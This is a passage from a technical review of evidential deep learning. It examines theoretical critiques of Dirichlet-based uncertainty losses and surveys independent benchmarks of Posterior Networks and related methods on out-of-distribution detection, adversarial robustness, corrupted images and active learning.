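The result also applies to losses other than the Posterior Network's. Reverse-KL training of a Prior Network has the same target on familiar inputs, with β in place of 1/λ, which is why two equally likely classes and β = 100 led to Dir(51,51) in the earlier example. Belief Matching, a 2020 method derived from variational inference, also has the same loss up to a constant if its prior is flat. Shen and colleagues conclude that the different motivations for these losses matter little, since all the losses train the network to match a Dirichlet that the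 designer fixed beforehand.

Sensoy et al.'s squared error also leads to a fixed target, but that target has no simple formula. The theorem assumes a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, whereas the original method removes the correct class's evidence before computing the penalty. The theorem doesn't cover Fisher-EDL, a later variant of the same model, because the "constant" in its loss changes with the network's output.

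These exceptions probably do not avoid the problem. The average of any loss that scores one label at a time depends only on the class probabilities, the output and the settings, so more data help the network estimate the class probabilities but do not change which output is best for given probabilities.

### Tests with more data and different λ

To test the prediction, Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on image datasets of increasing size. They focused on the reverse-KL Prior Network, Belief Matching, PostNet and NatPN, and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out images from the same source. Accuracy rose as the training sets grew, but mutual information stayed almost constant instead of vanishing. They found the same pattern on a toy problem with three clusters of points in a plane.

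A second experiment varied λ and measured aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a property of the data alone. It changed with λ. The formula for the target indicates how large the effect can be. The next table applies it to a photograph that clearly belongs to one of ten classes, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero:

| λ | Target Dirichlet | Total evidence | Aleatoric (average entropy, nats) | Epistemic (mutual information, nats) |
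|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dir(11, 1, …, 1) | 20 | 1.49 | 0.190 |
| 0.01 | Dir(101, 1, …, 1) | 110 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | Dir(1,001, 1, …, 1) | 1,010 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | Dir(10,001, 1, …, 1) | 10,010 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

At λ = 0.1, a network that reached its target would assign a perfectly clear photograph most of the maximum aleatoric uncertainty, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes. At the smallest λ, the error is negligible. The objection to the aleatoric estimate therefore holds in principle for every λ, but in practice it matters mainly for large ones. The objection to the epistemic estimate still matters when λ is tiny, because the target's epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero even for a network trained on very little data.

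λ also affected OOD detection. Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the four values in the table and averaged the AUROC over four OOD sets: house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ always gave better detection. Charpentier and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that λ made fairly little difference to the Posterior Network's scores.

The preference for small λ is hard to reconcile with interpreting the evidence as a count. At λ = 0.0001, the target gives every clear photograph 10,000 pseudo-counts for its class. The training set in these experiments had only about 4,000 images of each class, and most of those look nothing like that photograph.

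### Evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues propose that evidential networks are energy-based OOD detectors, which would explain why their evidence often identifies unfamiliar inputs even if it is not a count. The energy of an ordinary classifier's output is −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), the score that GEBM uses on graphs. If a network computes its Dirichlet parameters as αₖ = exp(zₖ), this energy is exactly −ln α₀, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest total evidence is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest energy.

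The training methods match too. A 2020 energy-based detector adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy. One applies when a familiar input's energy rises above a chosen level, and the other when an OOD training example's energy falls below a higher level. A Prior Network does almost the same thing, but sets the levels through its Dirichlet targets. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, these levels are about −ln 10,000 = −9.2 for familiar inputs and −ln 10 = −2.3 for unfamiliar ones. On this account, a small λ helps because it widens the gap between the two levels.

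The analogy is closest for models trained with out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Without such data, only the first level has a counterpart in the loss, which raises evidence on familiar inputs but doesn't constrain it elsewhere. Any drop in evidence on unfamiliar inputs must then come from the network's architecture or how it extrapolates.

To check whether the Dirichlet theory contributes anything of its own, Shen and colleagues replaced the reverse-KL loss with a plain squared error on logarithms:

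loss = Σₖ [ln αₖ − ln(1 + yₖ/λ)]²,

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. On real images, models trained with this loss did about as well at detecting OOD inputs, and also at detecting ambiguous ones. On the toy clusters, the choice of loss again made little difference. Belief Matching, which has neither a density nor OOD training data, could not separate the clusters from the empty space around them under either loss.

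The replacement loss is not equivalent to the original in general, however. For η = (0.7, 0.3) and λ = 0.01, its minimum is about Beta(25.3, 4.0), which puts the probability of the first class at 0.86 instead of 0.7. The two losses have nearly the same target only if each input clearly belongs to one class, as most CIFAR photographs do. The experiment therefore supports the energy reading for data with clean labels, but the losses are not interchangeable for noisy medical data, for example.

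Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to using one fixed network. Epistemic uncertainty should reflect how the learned model might have differed, and a single network contains no information about that. They propose training one network to imitate many, as the repairs section describes.

### Retraining as a standard

Jürgens and colleagues consider training an ordinary classifier many times, each time on a fresh set of N examples, and recording its prediction for one input. They call the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. They argue that a faithful second-order model should predict this spread, because it describes how much the classifier's prediction depends on the particular examples in its training set.

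For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's prediction is the observed frequency of heads. Its standard deviation across repetitions is 0.145 for ten tosses, 0.046 for 100 and 0.0046 for 10,000. These figures are close to those of the Bayesian posterior in the first table, although the two standards are based on different ideas of probability.

Their first two theorems show that losses without a regulariser do not reliably lead to this reference. As the previous section explained, this is because the inner loss does not determine the evidence, whether the network predicts classes or quantities, and the outer loss favours complete certainty.

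Their theorem for regularised losses states that, for any source of data, the best second-order distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. The proof rewrites the regulariser as a constraint, so that λ fixes the total uncertainty in the optimal outputs across the training points. If λ is small enough, this total is less than the reference requires.

That is a modest claim, since one unsuitable λ is enough to make it true, and it leaves open whether a well-chosen λ would work. For classifiers with unrestricted outputs, the formula from Shen and colleagues mostly answers this. Beta(71, 31) has about the right width for an input with 100 relevant labels, so λ = 0.01 suits only inputs with roughly that much data. The amount of relevant data usually varies across a dataset, so no single λ can be right for every input.

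### A simulated comparison

The reference distribution requires unlimited fresh data, so Jürgens and colleagues tested it in a simulation. Each input was a number x drawn evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of the positive class was

θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx).

The curve rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.9 in the middle of the range, then falls back to 0.5. It is simple, but the labels are so noisy that estimating it accurately takes a lot of data.

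They drew 100 training sets for each of N = 100, 500 and 1,000, and trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 32 units on each set. The evidential networks had the same architecture, except that they had two outputs instead of one, for the two parameters of a Beta distribution. All networks trained for 5,000 passes through the data, and the regularised versions used λ = 0.01. The comparison extended to x = 1, so half of the tested range contained no training data.

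With the outer loss and no regulariser, the evidential network's 95 per cent intervals were very narrow, as the theorem predicts. Regularisation widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no data. The inner loss produced wider intervals in the run plotted in the paper, but another run on the same data could look very different.

They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between certainty at 0.7 and an equal split between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.1. They computed it at 100 evenly spaced inputs for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was relatively high both with and without nearby training data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude did not clearly change the pattern.

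They also added a regulariser to the 40 long training runs from the previous section. Evidence under the outer loss then grew far more slowly, and evidence under the inner loss varied much less between runs. The regulariser therefore makes the result of training repeatable, which is useful, but it does not ensure that the result is correct.

Results for regression were similar. On the cubic curve that Amini and colleagues used, the evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the ordinary ones did, but they did not accurately estimate how much predictions varied across training sets. Adding the regulariser did not improve that estimate.

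### Ensembles also miss the reference

Other methods also fail this test. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extended the reference to include randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. They estimated it by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets. By the law of total variance, the spread is the sum of a part due to the data and a part due to the training procedure.

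A deep ensemble trains all its members on the same data, so it captures only the procedural part. In the regression experiments, an ensemble of ten underestimated the full spread, as did every other method evaluated, including ensembles whose members trained on resampled versions of the dataset.

The reference is also incomplete, because it measures how much predictions vary but not how wrong they are on average. Jiménez and colleagues show this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, where there is a lot. Regularisation kept every member of an ensemble from fitting the oscillations. The members all produced the same wrong curve there, so epistemic uncertainty was low and the ensemble's errors were counted as noise in the data. A method that perfectly matched the spread of retrained networks would make the same error.

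Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound. That advice suits an ensemble better than an evidential network, whose estimate can be too low or too high. With λ = 0.01, the network's estimate is too low for an input with ten relevant labels and too high for one with 10,000.

### Does a normalised density escape?

The criticism applies less obviously to the Posterior Network and its successors, which limit evidence with a normalised density. The identity between the loss and a KL divergence holds for any network, so training always favours outputs closer to Dir(1 + η/λ). But the conclusion that the network ends up at this target also assumes that it can produce the target at every input.

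A Posterior Network's pseudo-counts integrate to the number of training items over its latent space, so they cannot equal 1/λ everywhere. But they only need to equal 1/λ where the encoder places familiar inputs, and the encoder can raise the density there by packing those inputs more tightly.

The necessary packing seems mild, and a good classifier tends to form compact clusters anyway. For example, with 4,000 training images per class, λ = 0.0001 and six latent dimensions, the target of 10,000 pseudo-counts requires a density of 10,000/4,000 = 2.5. A class reaches this density by evenly filling a volume of 0.4, such as a six-dimensional cube with sides of 0.86. Each coordinate then has a standard deviation of 0.25 within the class, compared with 1 for the whole dataset after ordinary batch normalisation.

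Now suppose the training set is ten times smaller. For the network to output the same evidence as before, the class must have a density of 25, which it has in a cube with sides of 0.58. Shrinking distances within each class by about a third therefore makes up for having a tenth of the data. In a latent space with more dimensions, less shrinking would be enough.

This calculation shows that the budget need not prevent a Posterior Network from reaching the fixed target, but it does not prove that training leads there. Real classes do not fill cubes evenly, a flow with few steps can represent only some densities, and training may stop early. Neither 2024 paper analyses the contraction. Shen and colleagues assume that the model can reach the overall minimum. Jürgens and colleagues assume a universally flexible network for the outer loss and tested only networks that output evidence directly.

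The strongest evidence that the criticism extends to density-based models comes from experiments. With a fixed latent space, a Posterior Network's evidence would grow in proportion to the training set, because its formula multiplies each density by the number of items in the class. Mutual information stayed nearly constant in the sample-size experiment, which suggests that something offsets this growth, and contraction is a plausible candidate. NatPN's flat result is weaker evidence because its certainty budget does not depend on the size of the training set. For graphs, Meneghini and colleagues likewise found no consistent decline as the data grew. A direct test would measure the volume each class occupies in the latent space as the training set grows, but none of these papers did this.

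The argument also suggests that we could block the contraction by training the encoder first, freezing it, and then fitting the flows by maximum likelihood. The latent distances could then no longer adjust to λ, so ten times as much data from the same source would give about ten times as many pseudo-counts, though their units would remain arbitrary. Charpentier and colleagues tried fitting the flows after training the encoder, but they did not test how the evidence changed with the amount of data.

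Even at the fixed target, the budget, unlike direct parameterisation, keeps evidence low in most of the latent space. This helps only if the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs there. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional latent space and plotted its uncertainty. Uncertainty was high away from the training positions, as intended, but the encoder had placed the OOD images in the same region as the familiar ones. Two dimensions leave less room than the usual six, so collapse may be more severe in this plot than in ordinary use.

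### What remains for ranking

Many applications use only the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, not the size of the evidence. For example, a system might refer the most uncertain 5 per cent of cases to a person, or an OOD detector might rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this and think it probably explains why evidential models perform well on such tasks. They suggest that the scores may work as estimates of density in the network's feature space, but say more research is needed.

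The fixed target limits this defence because it also affects some rankings. In active learning, for instance, a system chooses which examples to label next, and should favour inputs with few labelled neighbours. An evidential classifier that has reached its target gives the same total evidence to every input within the familiar region, however well the training data cover it. A real network may still rank these inputs usefully because training has not reached the target, but the ranking then depends on when training stops. This problem does not arise when telling familiar inputs from entirely unfamiliar ones, because the loss sets no target for unfamiliar inputs unless training includes OOD data.

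Another reply is that the standard itself is debatable. Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that their reference is the true epistemic uncertainty. The reference depends on the ordinary model's architecture, loss and optimiser, and it follows the frequentist approach to statistics, which a Bayesian need not accept. But changing the standard would only partly answer the criticism. The Bayesian posterior for a coin also narrows as tosses accumulate, so the fixed target fails that standard as well.

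A more promising reply is that the evidence measures a different kind of uncertainty. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the loss as a "tempered" form of Bayesian updating, in which each label counts as τ = 1/λ labels. With λ = 0.01, a single label turns the flat prior into Beta(101, 1) or Beta(1, 101), and for a 70/30 input the loss averages their parameters to give Beta(71, 31). They accept that the resulting uncertainty does not disappear with unlimited data. They regard it as "distributional" uncertainty, the third category that Malinin and Gales had proposed, and say that uncertainty about the network's parameters is missing because there is only one network.

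As support, they report that vacuity closely follows mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Much of this agreement holds by construction, because all three measures come from the same Dirichlet and each is roughly proportional to 1/α₀ for large α₀. For Beta(71, 31), the approximation for mutual information, (K − 1)/(2α₀), gives 0.0049 nats, which matches the exact value to four decimal places. Their results on corrupted images are more informative. All three measures rose with corruption severity, while an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty followed a different trend.

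On this interpretation, it is no longer a fault that the score stays constant as the training set grows, because more data from the same source do not make a different source familiar. However, the score can no longer be used to tell whether collecting more data from the same source would improve a prediction, and being able to tell this was one of the main reasons for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

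In some problems, uncertainty should remain no matter how much data of the same kind is collected. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* treats the probability of a click on a search result as the probability that a user looks at its position multiplied by the result's relevance. A click rate of 20 per cent could mean that half the users looked and 40 per cent of them found the result relevant, or that a quarter looked and 80 per cent did. More clicks at the same position cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. The entropy regulariser favours spreading probability over all explanations that fit about equally well, which is reasonable here, although λ still affects the width of the spread.

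## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: independent tests, 2021–2026

A Posterior Network treats an input as unfamiliar when the density at its latent position is low. This can fail in two ways. The density model may assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to the training images, or the encoder may place an unfamiliar image among familiar ones, where a high density is correct.

### How density and features can mislead

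In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that a flow fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs gives SVHN house numbers a higher density than the photographs. In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues found that such failures occur because flows learn mostly how neighbouring pixels correlate and very little about the objects shown.

The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose familiar images follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A typical image then lies at a squared distance of about 3,072 from the centre, and almost none lie near the centre, although the density is highest there. Foreign images with the same average but half the spread lie at a squared distance of about 768. The log density falls by half the squared distance, so it is higher for the foreign images by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats. In six dimensions the difference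 is only 2.25 nats, a density ratio of about 9. Moving the density from pixels to a small latent space therefore makes this failure much milder. Features learned for classification also drop much of the pixel detail that leads a flow to assign high density to foreign images.

A classifier can still map an unfamiliar input, such as a tractor, to nearly the same features as a training class, such as cats. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) attribute this feature collapse to the training task, because a classifier can discard most of its input and keep only what separates the training classes.

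One remedy is to tie distances between features to distances between inputs, so that for any two inputs

c₁ × (input distance) ≤ (feature distance) ≤ c₂ × (input distance).

The lower bound rules out collapse, but no continuous encoder from 3,072 dimensions to six can satisfy it everywhere, so it cannot be imposed on the Posterior Network's whole encoder. Another remedy is to make the features carry more information than classification needs, for instance by training a second network to reconstruct the input from them. Postels and colleagues place the Posterior Network among methods of this second kind because its entropy regulariser rewards low densities, which spreads out the latent positions. At the usual weight of 10⁻⁵ that reward is tiny, so the model has little explicit protection against collapse.

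### Adversarial perturbations

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for the small input changes that do the most damage. They compared the Posterior Network, a reverse-KL Prior Network, Sensoy et al.'s model and a distilled network that imitates an ensemble. The team worked at the Technical University of Munich and Charpentier had designed the Posterior Network, so this was not an outside test, but the results were unfavourable.

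Each attack may move an input by at most a fixed Euclidean distance, called the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by 0.009, or about two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

For the attacks that aimed to change the predicted class, Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether differential entropy could distinguish the altered images from the originals. The table gives AUC-PR on CIFAR-10. With equal numbers of altered and original images, random guessing scores 50, and ranking every original above every altered image scores 30.7.

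| Model | Radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Prior Network | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Distilled network | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Sensoy et al.'s model | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

The Posterior Network was the best at detecting the smallest changes and the worst at detecting the largest. At radius 4.0, nearly every altered image scored as more familiar than the originals. This happened because the attack, although not aimed at uncertainty, maximises the cross-entropy of the mean prediction. For a Dirichlet, this is ln α₀ − ln α_y, where y is the correct class. Adding evidence for any wrong class raises this quantity, so a strong attack tends to push the image into the middle of another class's cluster.

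By contrast, the Posterior Network detected large perturbations to the motor measurements of Sensorless Drive, scoring 85.0 at radius 2.0 and 99.0 at radius 4.0, but only 36.9 at radius 0.5. No other model exceeded 54 at any radius. These inputs have no fixed range, so a large change can move them entirely outside the training region, where the certainty budget works as intended.

Kopetzki and colleagues also report that, under attack, certainty no longer indicates which predictions are correct. For the Posterior Network on CIFAR-10, the AUC-PR fell from 98.7 to 7.8 at radius 0.5. Much of that drop may come from the metric. The scores make sense only if correct predictions are the positive class, and a successful attack leaves few correct predictions, so the score for random guessing also falls sharply.

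A second kind of attack targeted the uncertainty estimates, altering images so that CIFAR-10 photographs looked unfamiliar or house numbers looked familiar. Without an attack, the Posterior Network separated the two datasets with an AUC-PR of 81.8, the distilled network with 82.8 and Sensoy et al.'s model with 80.3. The Prior Network scored 54.4, even though it had trained on CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Altering the photographs within a radius of 0.1 lowered the Posterior Network's score to 64.3, and a radius of 0.5 lowered it to 22.4. No other model scored above 28.9 at a radius of 0.5. With 10,000 photographs and 26,032 house numbers, guessing would score about 28, and ranking every house number as more familiar than every photograph would score 15.4, the lowest score in these tests.

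Attacks can find harmful perturbations but cannot prove that none exist, so Kopetzki and colleagues used randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the majority verdict, here "familiar" or "unfamiliar". A large enough majority proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the verdict. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the Posterior Network gave a correct and certified verdict for 99.3 per cent of the unfamiliar house numbers but only 23.6 per cent of the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. It wrongly certified nearly all the other photographs as unfamiliar. The Prior Network's figures were 3.7 and 83.2 per cent. Training with noisy images brought the Posterior Network to 93.4 and 63.3 per cent, while training on attacked images mostly improved results on one dataset but worsened them on the other.

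The study did not test an ordinary network or an ensemble. Ordinary classifiers are also known to be easy to attack, so the results show that evidential uncertainty is fragile, but not whether it is more fragile than the alternatives.

### Single-pass methods on corrupted images

An uncertainty score can also be useful if it warns of errors on degraded versions of familiar images. Postels and colleagues trained several single-pass methods with the same encoder, a ResNet-50, and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives each method's accuracy on clean images and its AUROC on corrupted ones, which measures how well its uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones. SNGP constrains feature distances and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. DDU (Deep Deterministic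 Uncertainty) uses a similar constraint and, after training, fits one Gaussian to each class's features.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 errors | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 88.2 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 76.2 |
| Dropout | 88.5 | 86.6 | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Ensemble | 91.0 | 85.0 | 62.8 | 82.4 |
| SNGP | 90.3 | 83.3 | 61.1 | 78.8 |
| DDU | 88.4 | 67.3 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
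| Posterior Network | 88.2 | 78.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the Posterior Network did about as well as the entropy of a plain network, which needs no flows. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly worse at detecting errors and lost nine points of accuracy. Postels and colleagues attribute the loss to the latent space, which needed ten dimensions or fewer for stable training. The same instability kept them from extending the model to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

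They argue that density methods in general give weak results because an input's position in feature space contains information unrelated to whether the prediction is right. An image can be unusual but easy to classify, or typical but ambiguous. They add that these methods fit a density under one fixed set of weights, so they ignore other networks that are also consistent with the training data.

A method can detect OOD inputs well and still have this weakness. In a separate comparison, which did not include the Posterior Network, a density method with compute-intensive pretraining separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.2, compared with 93.7 for the ensemble. On corrupted images, however, it detected its own errors with an AUROC of 79.4, compared with 85.0 for the ensemble. The single-pass methods that Postels and colleagues timed were still faster than dropout, taking between 0.35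 and 0.55 milliseconds per image. Dropout with ten passes took 5.2 milliseconds, and a plain network took 0.36.

### Pretraining, architecture and priors

The most favourable later result for the Munich models comes from the Munich group itself, in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023). They varied the encoder and training of NatPN on CIFAR-100 and averaged OOD detection scores over five datasets: house numbers, house numbers with unscaled pixels, faces, tissue scans and the everyday photographs of STL10.

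With a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet, NatPN's evidence scored 89.1 on OOD detection and its accuracy was 84.2 per cent. Without pretraining, the figures were 85.8 and 78.5. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 reduced the OOD score to 76.9, and pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 gave 78.5. This pattern is consistent with feature collapse. An encoder that has already converged on 100 classes may have lost the features needed to recognise anything else, while classifying ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires it to retain more. Newer encoders also raised the OOD score, which was 81.8 with a small ResNet-18 and 90.2 with a Swin transformer.

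These averages are hard to compare with other work. The five datasets include the unscaled one, which suits a normalised density, and the STL10 photographs come from ImageNet, so the encoder's pretraining data probably included some of them. The only competing model was DUE, another single-pass method, built on a Gaussian process. The comparison included no ensemble or plain network. With the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, DUE scored 90.2 using total uncertainty, slightly above NatPN's 89.1.

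Training the encoder and flow together gave better results on most measures than fitting the flow to a frozen encoder. When trained together, the encoder can compress the latent space until the evidence reaches its fixed target. Freezing the encoder prevents this but may make detection somewhat worse.

Constraints on feature distances reduced collapse in toy examples, mostly because of the residual connections they require. Training the encoder to allow reconstruction did not prevent collapse. On real data, the distance constraints improved detection for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or the tissue scans. They could also reduce accuracy under distribution shift. For example, an encoder that must preserve colour does worse on coloured digits after training on grey ones. The choice of prior made relatively little difference.

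In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared models that share essentially the same loss, which helps to isolate what flows contribute. Belief Matching, which uses neither flows nor OOD training data, failed on the toy clusters, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 neither gave a clear advantage. A toy problem with two input dimensions needs no encoder that could discard information, so success on it is weak evidence of success on images.

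### The November 2026 benchmark on ImageNet

Most of these tests used small images and at most 100 classes. In their *probly* paper, Hofman and colleagues ran 23 uncertainty methods and a plain network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. All methods used a ResNet-50 that started from the standard pretrained weights and trained for 20 more epochs (passes through the data). Scores are averages over three runs.

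The benchmark is not neutral, because one of its authors, Eyke Hüllermeier, co-wrote the 2022 and 2023 proofs against evidential losses, and the paper presents its results as further support for that criticism. However, the code and settings are public, so defenders of the methods can rerun the tests.

Selective prediction lets a model reject the inputs it is most uncertain about. As the share of rejected inputs rises from zero towards 100 per cent, accuracy on the rest should rise. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share rejected, so it depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well it ranks inputs by uncertainty. A network that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 80 if it rejects inputs at random and 97.9 if it rejects all its errors first. For a network that is right 70 per cent of the time, the scores are 70 and 95.0.

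The OOD detection tests used two near datasets and two far ones. The near datasets were SSB-hard, which contains 49,000 images from classes easily confused with those of ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains 5,879 images that people checked individually for ImageNet objects. The far datasets were iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and Textures. Hofman and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, using CIFAR-100 as the near dataset and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and scenes from Places365 as the far ones.

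The table gives the area for selective prediction and the AUROC for OOD detection, both multiplied by 100. The credal method uses ten networks to produce a set of probability distributions instead of a second-order distribution.

| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
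| Ensemble of ten | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 92.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 99.6 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| DDU | 92.8 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| Sensoy et al.'s model | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| NatPN | – | – | – | 88.8 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

On ImageNet, the Posterior Network ranked last of the 24 entries in both OOD tests, not far above guessing, and second to last in selective prediction. Sensoy et al.'s model ranked 18th in selective prediction and near-OOD detection and 19th in far-OOD detection, ahead of some methods with no evidential component. Both models scored below the plain network on every measure. The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 2.1 points for these models on ImageNet.

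The ensemble's lead over the plain network was modest, at 0.6 points on the near datasets and 4.1 on the far ones. All its members started from the same pretrained weights, so they differed only through the randomness of further training. Starting from different weights might have made them more diverse.

The Posterior Network's ImageNet result probably reflects the test setup as well as the method. Its flat prior contributes one pseudo-count per class, or 1,000 in total. To give the correct class a probability of one half, the model needs 998 pseudo-counts for that class, compared with eight in a ten-class problem. With about 1,280 training images per class, this requires a density of about 0.78 at the image's position in the latent space. The benchmark used 16 latent dimensions, six flow steps per class and λ = 10⁻⁵, so the encoder had to fit 1,000 dense clusters into 16 dimensions. The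 original experiments used at most ten classes. The loss of accuracy that Postels and colleagues saw with 100 classes is consistent with this explanation, and lower accuracy may account for part of the poor selective prediction score. The summary tables do not report accuracy separately.

Hofman and colleagues also changed the settings of Sensoy et al.'s model. They computed the evidence with an exponential function, whereas Sensoy and colleagues had used functions such as ReLU. They raised the weight of the penalty for misleading evidence to 1.0 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, but to only 0.01 over five epochs on ImageNet. A full-strength penalty may be impractical with as many classes as ImageNet has, but the lower weight does less to keep evidence low.

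Results also depend on the score used to measure uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by vacuity for both evidential models. For methods that produce several predictions, they also tried alternatives to mutual information. On iNaturalist, replacing mutual information with a measure based only on the most likely class lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 81.5 to 75.3 and SNGP's from 78.1 to 50.6. They did not run this comparison for the evidential models, which might have done somewhat better with another score.

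On CIFAR-10, where the Posterior Network was closer to its original setting, it trailed the plain network by 3.5 points on near datasets and 2.5 on far ones. The gap between Sensoy et al.'s model and the plain network on the far datasets was within the variation between runs. These results are more representative of small problems, where the methods work but a plain network does as well or better.

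NatPN's AUROC of 22.0 is so far below 50 that reversing its score would have made it a fair detector. The paper does not explain this result. Charpentier and colleagues reported good detection for NatPN on CIFAR-100, and the original paper gave an AUROC of 81.7 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. NatPN's low selective prediction score suggests that the classifier was also poor, so a training or implementation problem seems at least as likely as a flaw in the method. Results for single-pass methods also vary widely between laboratories. DDU separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 66.3 in the tests by Postels and colleagues, but averaged 93.5 on the four far datasets here.

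DDU is also the best evidence that latent densities don't always fail. It fits simple Gaussians to the features of a trained network, and on CIFAR-10 it beat the ensemble at far-OOD detection. On ImageNet it did better than the plain network on far datasets but much worse on near ones. It differs from the Posterior Network in having a constrained encoder, a wide feature space and a density that plays no part in training the classifier. The benchmark doesn't show which of these differences matters most, but it suggests that the Posterior Network's poor result comes from how it uses density rather than from density itself.

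### Choosing what to label next

Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, where epistemic uncertainty should be most useful. On CIFAR-10, each model started with 1,000 labelled images and picked 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. They scored each model by its accuracy averaged over the rounds.

A plain network scored 79.4 with randomly selected images and 81.5 with images selected because their top two classes had similar probabilities. The ensemble scored 84.3. The Posterior Network scored 79.5 with images selected by vacuity, about the same as the plain network with random images, and Sensoy et al.'s model scored 62.2. On a tabular dataset of handwritten letters with 26 classes, the plain network with random selection scored 93.4, the Posterior Network 88.0 and Sensoy et al.'s model 17.7.

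A bad choice of examples doesn't fully explain the score of 17.7, because a network should learn more than that even from poorly chosen letters. Three other methods, including SNGP, failed similarly on the letters, which suggests that the training settings were unsuitable. Most of the non-evidential methods beat a plain network trained on randomly selected letters. On a second tabular dataset, which was synthetic and had five classes, no ensemble, Bayesian, credal or single-pass method beat the plain network with random selection. Choosing examples by total uncertainty generally worked better on that dataset than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty.

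### Whether the two scores are separate

A model could detect unfamiliar inputs well and still fail to separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to ambiguous data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on ImageNet with reimplementations of Bayesian, evidential and single-pass methods. It found that no existing method, including ensembles, provides a pair of scores that each respond to only one source of uncertainty. Tasks that need only a general estimate of when a prediction may be wrong were easier, and performance on them was close to levelling off.

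For evidential classifiers, simple arithmetic shows one reason. Suppose all the evidence, an amount e, falls on one of K classes, which gives Dir(1 + e, 1, …, 1). The epistemic score, vacuity, is K/(K + e). The Posterior Network's aleatoric score in the *probly* benchmark is 1 minus the highest mean probability, which works out as

1 − (1 + e)/(K + e) = (K − 1)/(K + e).

When all the evidence goes to one class, the aleatoric score is (K − 1)/K times the vacuity, where K is the number of classes, so the two scores rank such inputs in the same order. With ten classes and 90 pseudo-counts for one of them, the vacuity is 0.10 and the aleatoric score is 0.09. The rankings can differ only when the model divides its evidence among classes. If two classes get 45 pseudo-counts each, the vacuity is still 0.10, but the aleatoric score rises to 0.54.

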